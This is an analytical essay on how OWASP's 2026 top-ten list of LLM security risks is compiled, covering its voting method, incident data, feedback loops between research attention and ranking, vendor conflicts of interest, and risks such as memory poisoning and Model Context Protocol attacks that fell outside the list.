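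The old weaknesses also appear in code written by language models. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found 17 classes of vulnerability in this code and matched them to categories in OWASP's 2021 web list, such as injection and broken access control. Security teams can therefore use controls they already have. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that many vulnerabilities in AI agents belong to classes long familiar from older systems. A developer who reads only the LLM list could miss these.

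Two differences limit what we can learn about AI from the web list. No body has as much contractual power over companies that deploy language models as the card industry has over shops, although insurers and large customers have some. Prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, also has no reliable fix that developers can build into their tools. The precedent is more encouraging for excessive agency, because a framework could give every new agent minimal permissions by default.

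### How attention feeds back into the ranking

A high rank can help keep a risk on the list. Researchers cite the rank when they choose a topic, companies build testing tools, and people use those tools to find more flaws. They report the flaws in CVE records and conference talks, which practitioners may remember when they next vote. Sponsors and other vendors, some of whose staff help make the list, can profit at several of these steps.

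Lambros and Wilson acknowledge part of this problem, writing that voters may be influenced by what they have read recently and by the previous year's list. Their paper, an exploratory analysis and not an official OWASP document, also gives details of the 2026 method that the press accounts left out. Only about 29 practitioners scored the candidate risks. OWASP used each risk's median rank, so one or two people with a commercial interest couldn't have moved it far, but a median gives no protection if most voters have read the same articles.

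The incident data could be part of the loop too. Of the 6,639 classified records, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from AIAAIC's collection of harms. Since most of the records are reported flaws, a risk that attracts more researchers will tend to have more of them. Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many cases the classifiers had missed for poisoning, vector weaknesses and unbounded consumption, so the vote alone decided those entries' places.

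Effective defense lowers the number of successful attacks, which is how OWASP explains why prompt injection came only twelfth in the incident data. Because research also raises the number of reported flaws, a count that combines flaws and attacks can't show which effect is larger.

A vendor that advertises protection against the "number one risk" is relying partly on a choice of formula. In the 2026 calculation, Lambros and Wilson combined the vote and the data in two ways. One method put prompt injection first, but a simpler one based only on ranks put sensitive information disclosure first. They treat the two risks as joint leaders.

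However, a category can get plenty of attention and still be dropped, as insecure plugin design was after one edition. The voters weren't simply repeating the incident record, either. Lambros and Wilson compared the voters' ranking with the incident ranking using a weighted Cohen's kappa and got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so they couldn't rule out agreement by chance.

People who set priorities can at least tell readers what they stand to gain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and that another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. It adds that its recommendations could expand the market for both companies. OWASP could ask its voters to disclose their interests too.

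### Risks outside the ten

The 2026 vote covered 20 candidate risks, and all ten that made the list were carried over from 2025. Voters ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth and attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, seventh. Both had few recorded incidents, and neither got its own entry. Lambros and Wilson write only that the group is tracking them.

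Memory poisoning appears on OWASP's list for agents, which is separate from its LLM list, so a developer who reads both will find it. But if a customer's questionnaire covers only the LLM list, the supplier has no commercial reason to mention memory poisoning.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) studied security issues that developers had reported in AI projects and found many that OWASP, Cisco and AVID had overlooked. The most frequent was software components failing to work together when the program ran. Developers also often used "pickle", a file format that can run hidden code when someone opens it. OWASP's advice to vet models and data before use was often hard to follow, because developers can't easily see what is inside them.

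None of these studies measures whether listing one risk takes effort away from others. It probably does in some companies, since a security team has limited hours and a customer or auditor may ask only about the ten entries. But the team at the small German company said that without the list it would have missed some of the risks altogether.

A checklist does the most harm when a company treats it as complete. Buyers and auditors could easily reduce that danger by using their questionnaires to ask each supplier for the most serious risk in its product that the list doesn't cover.
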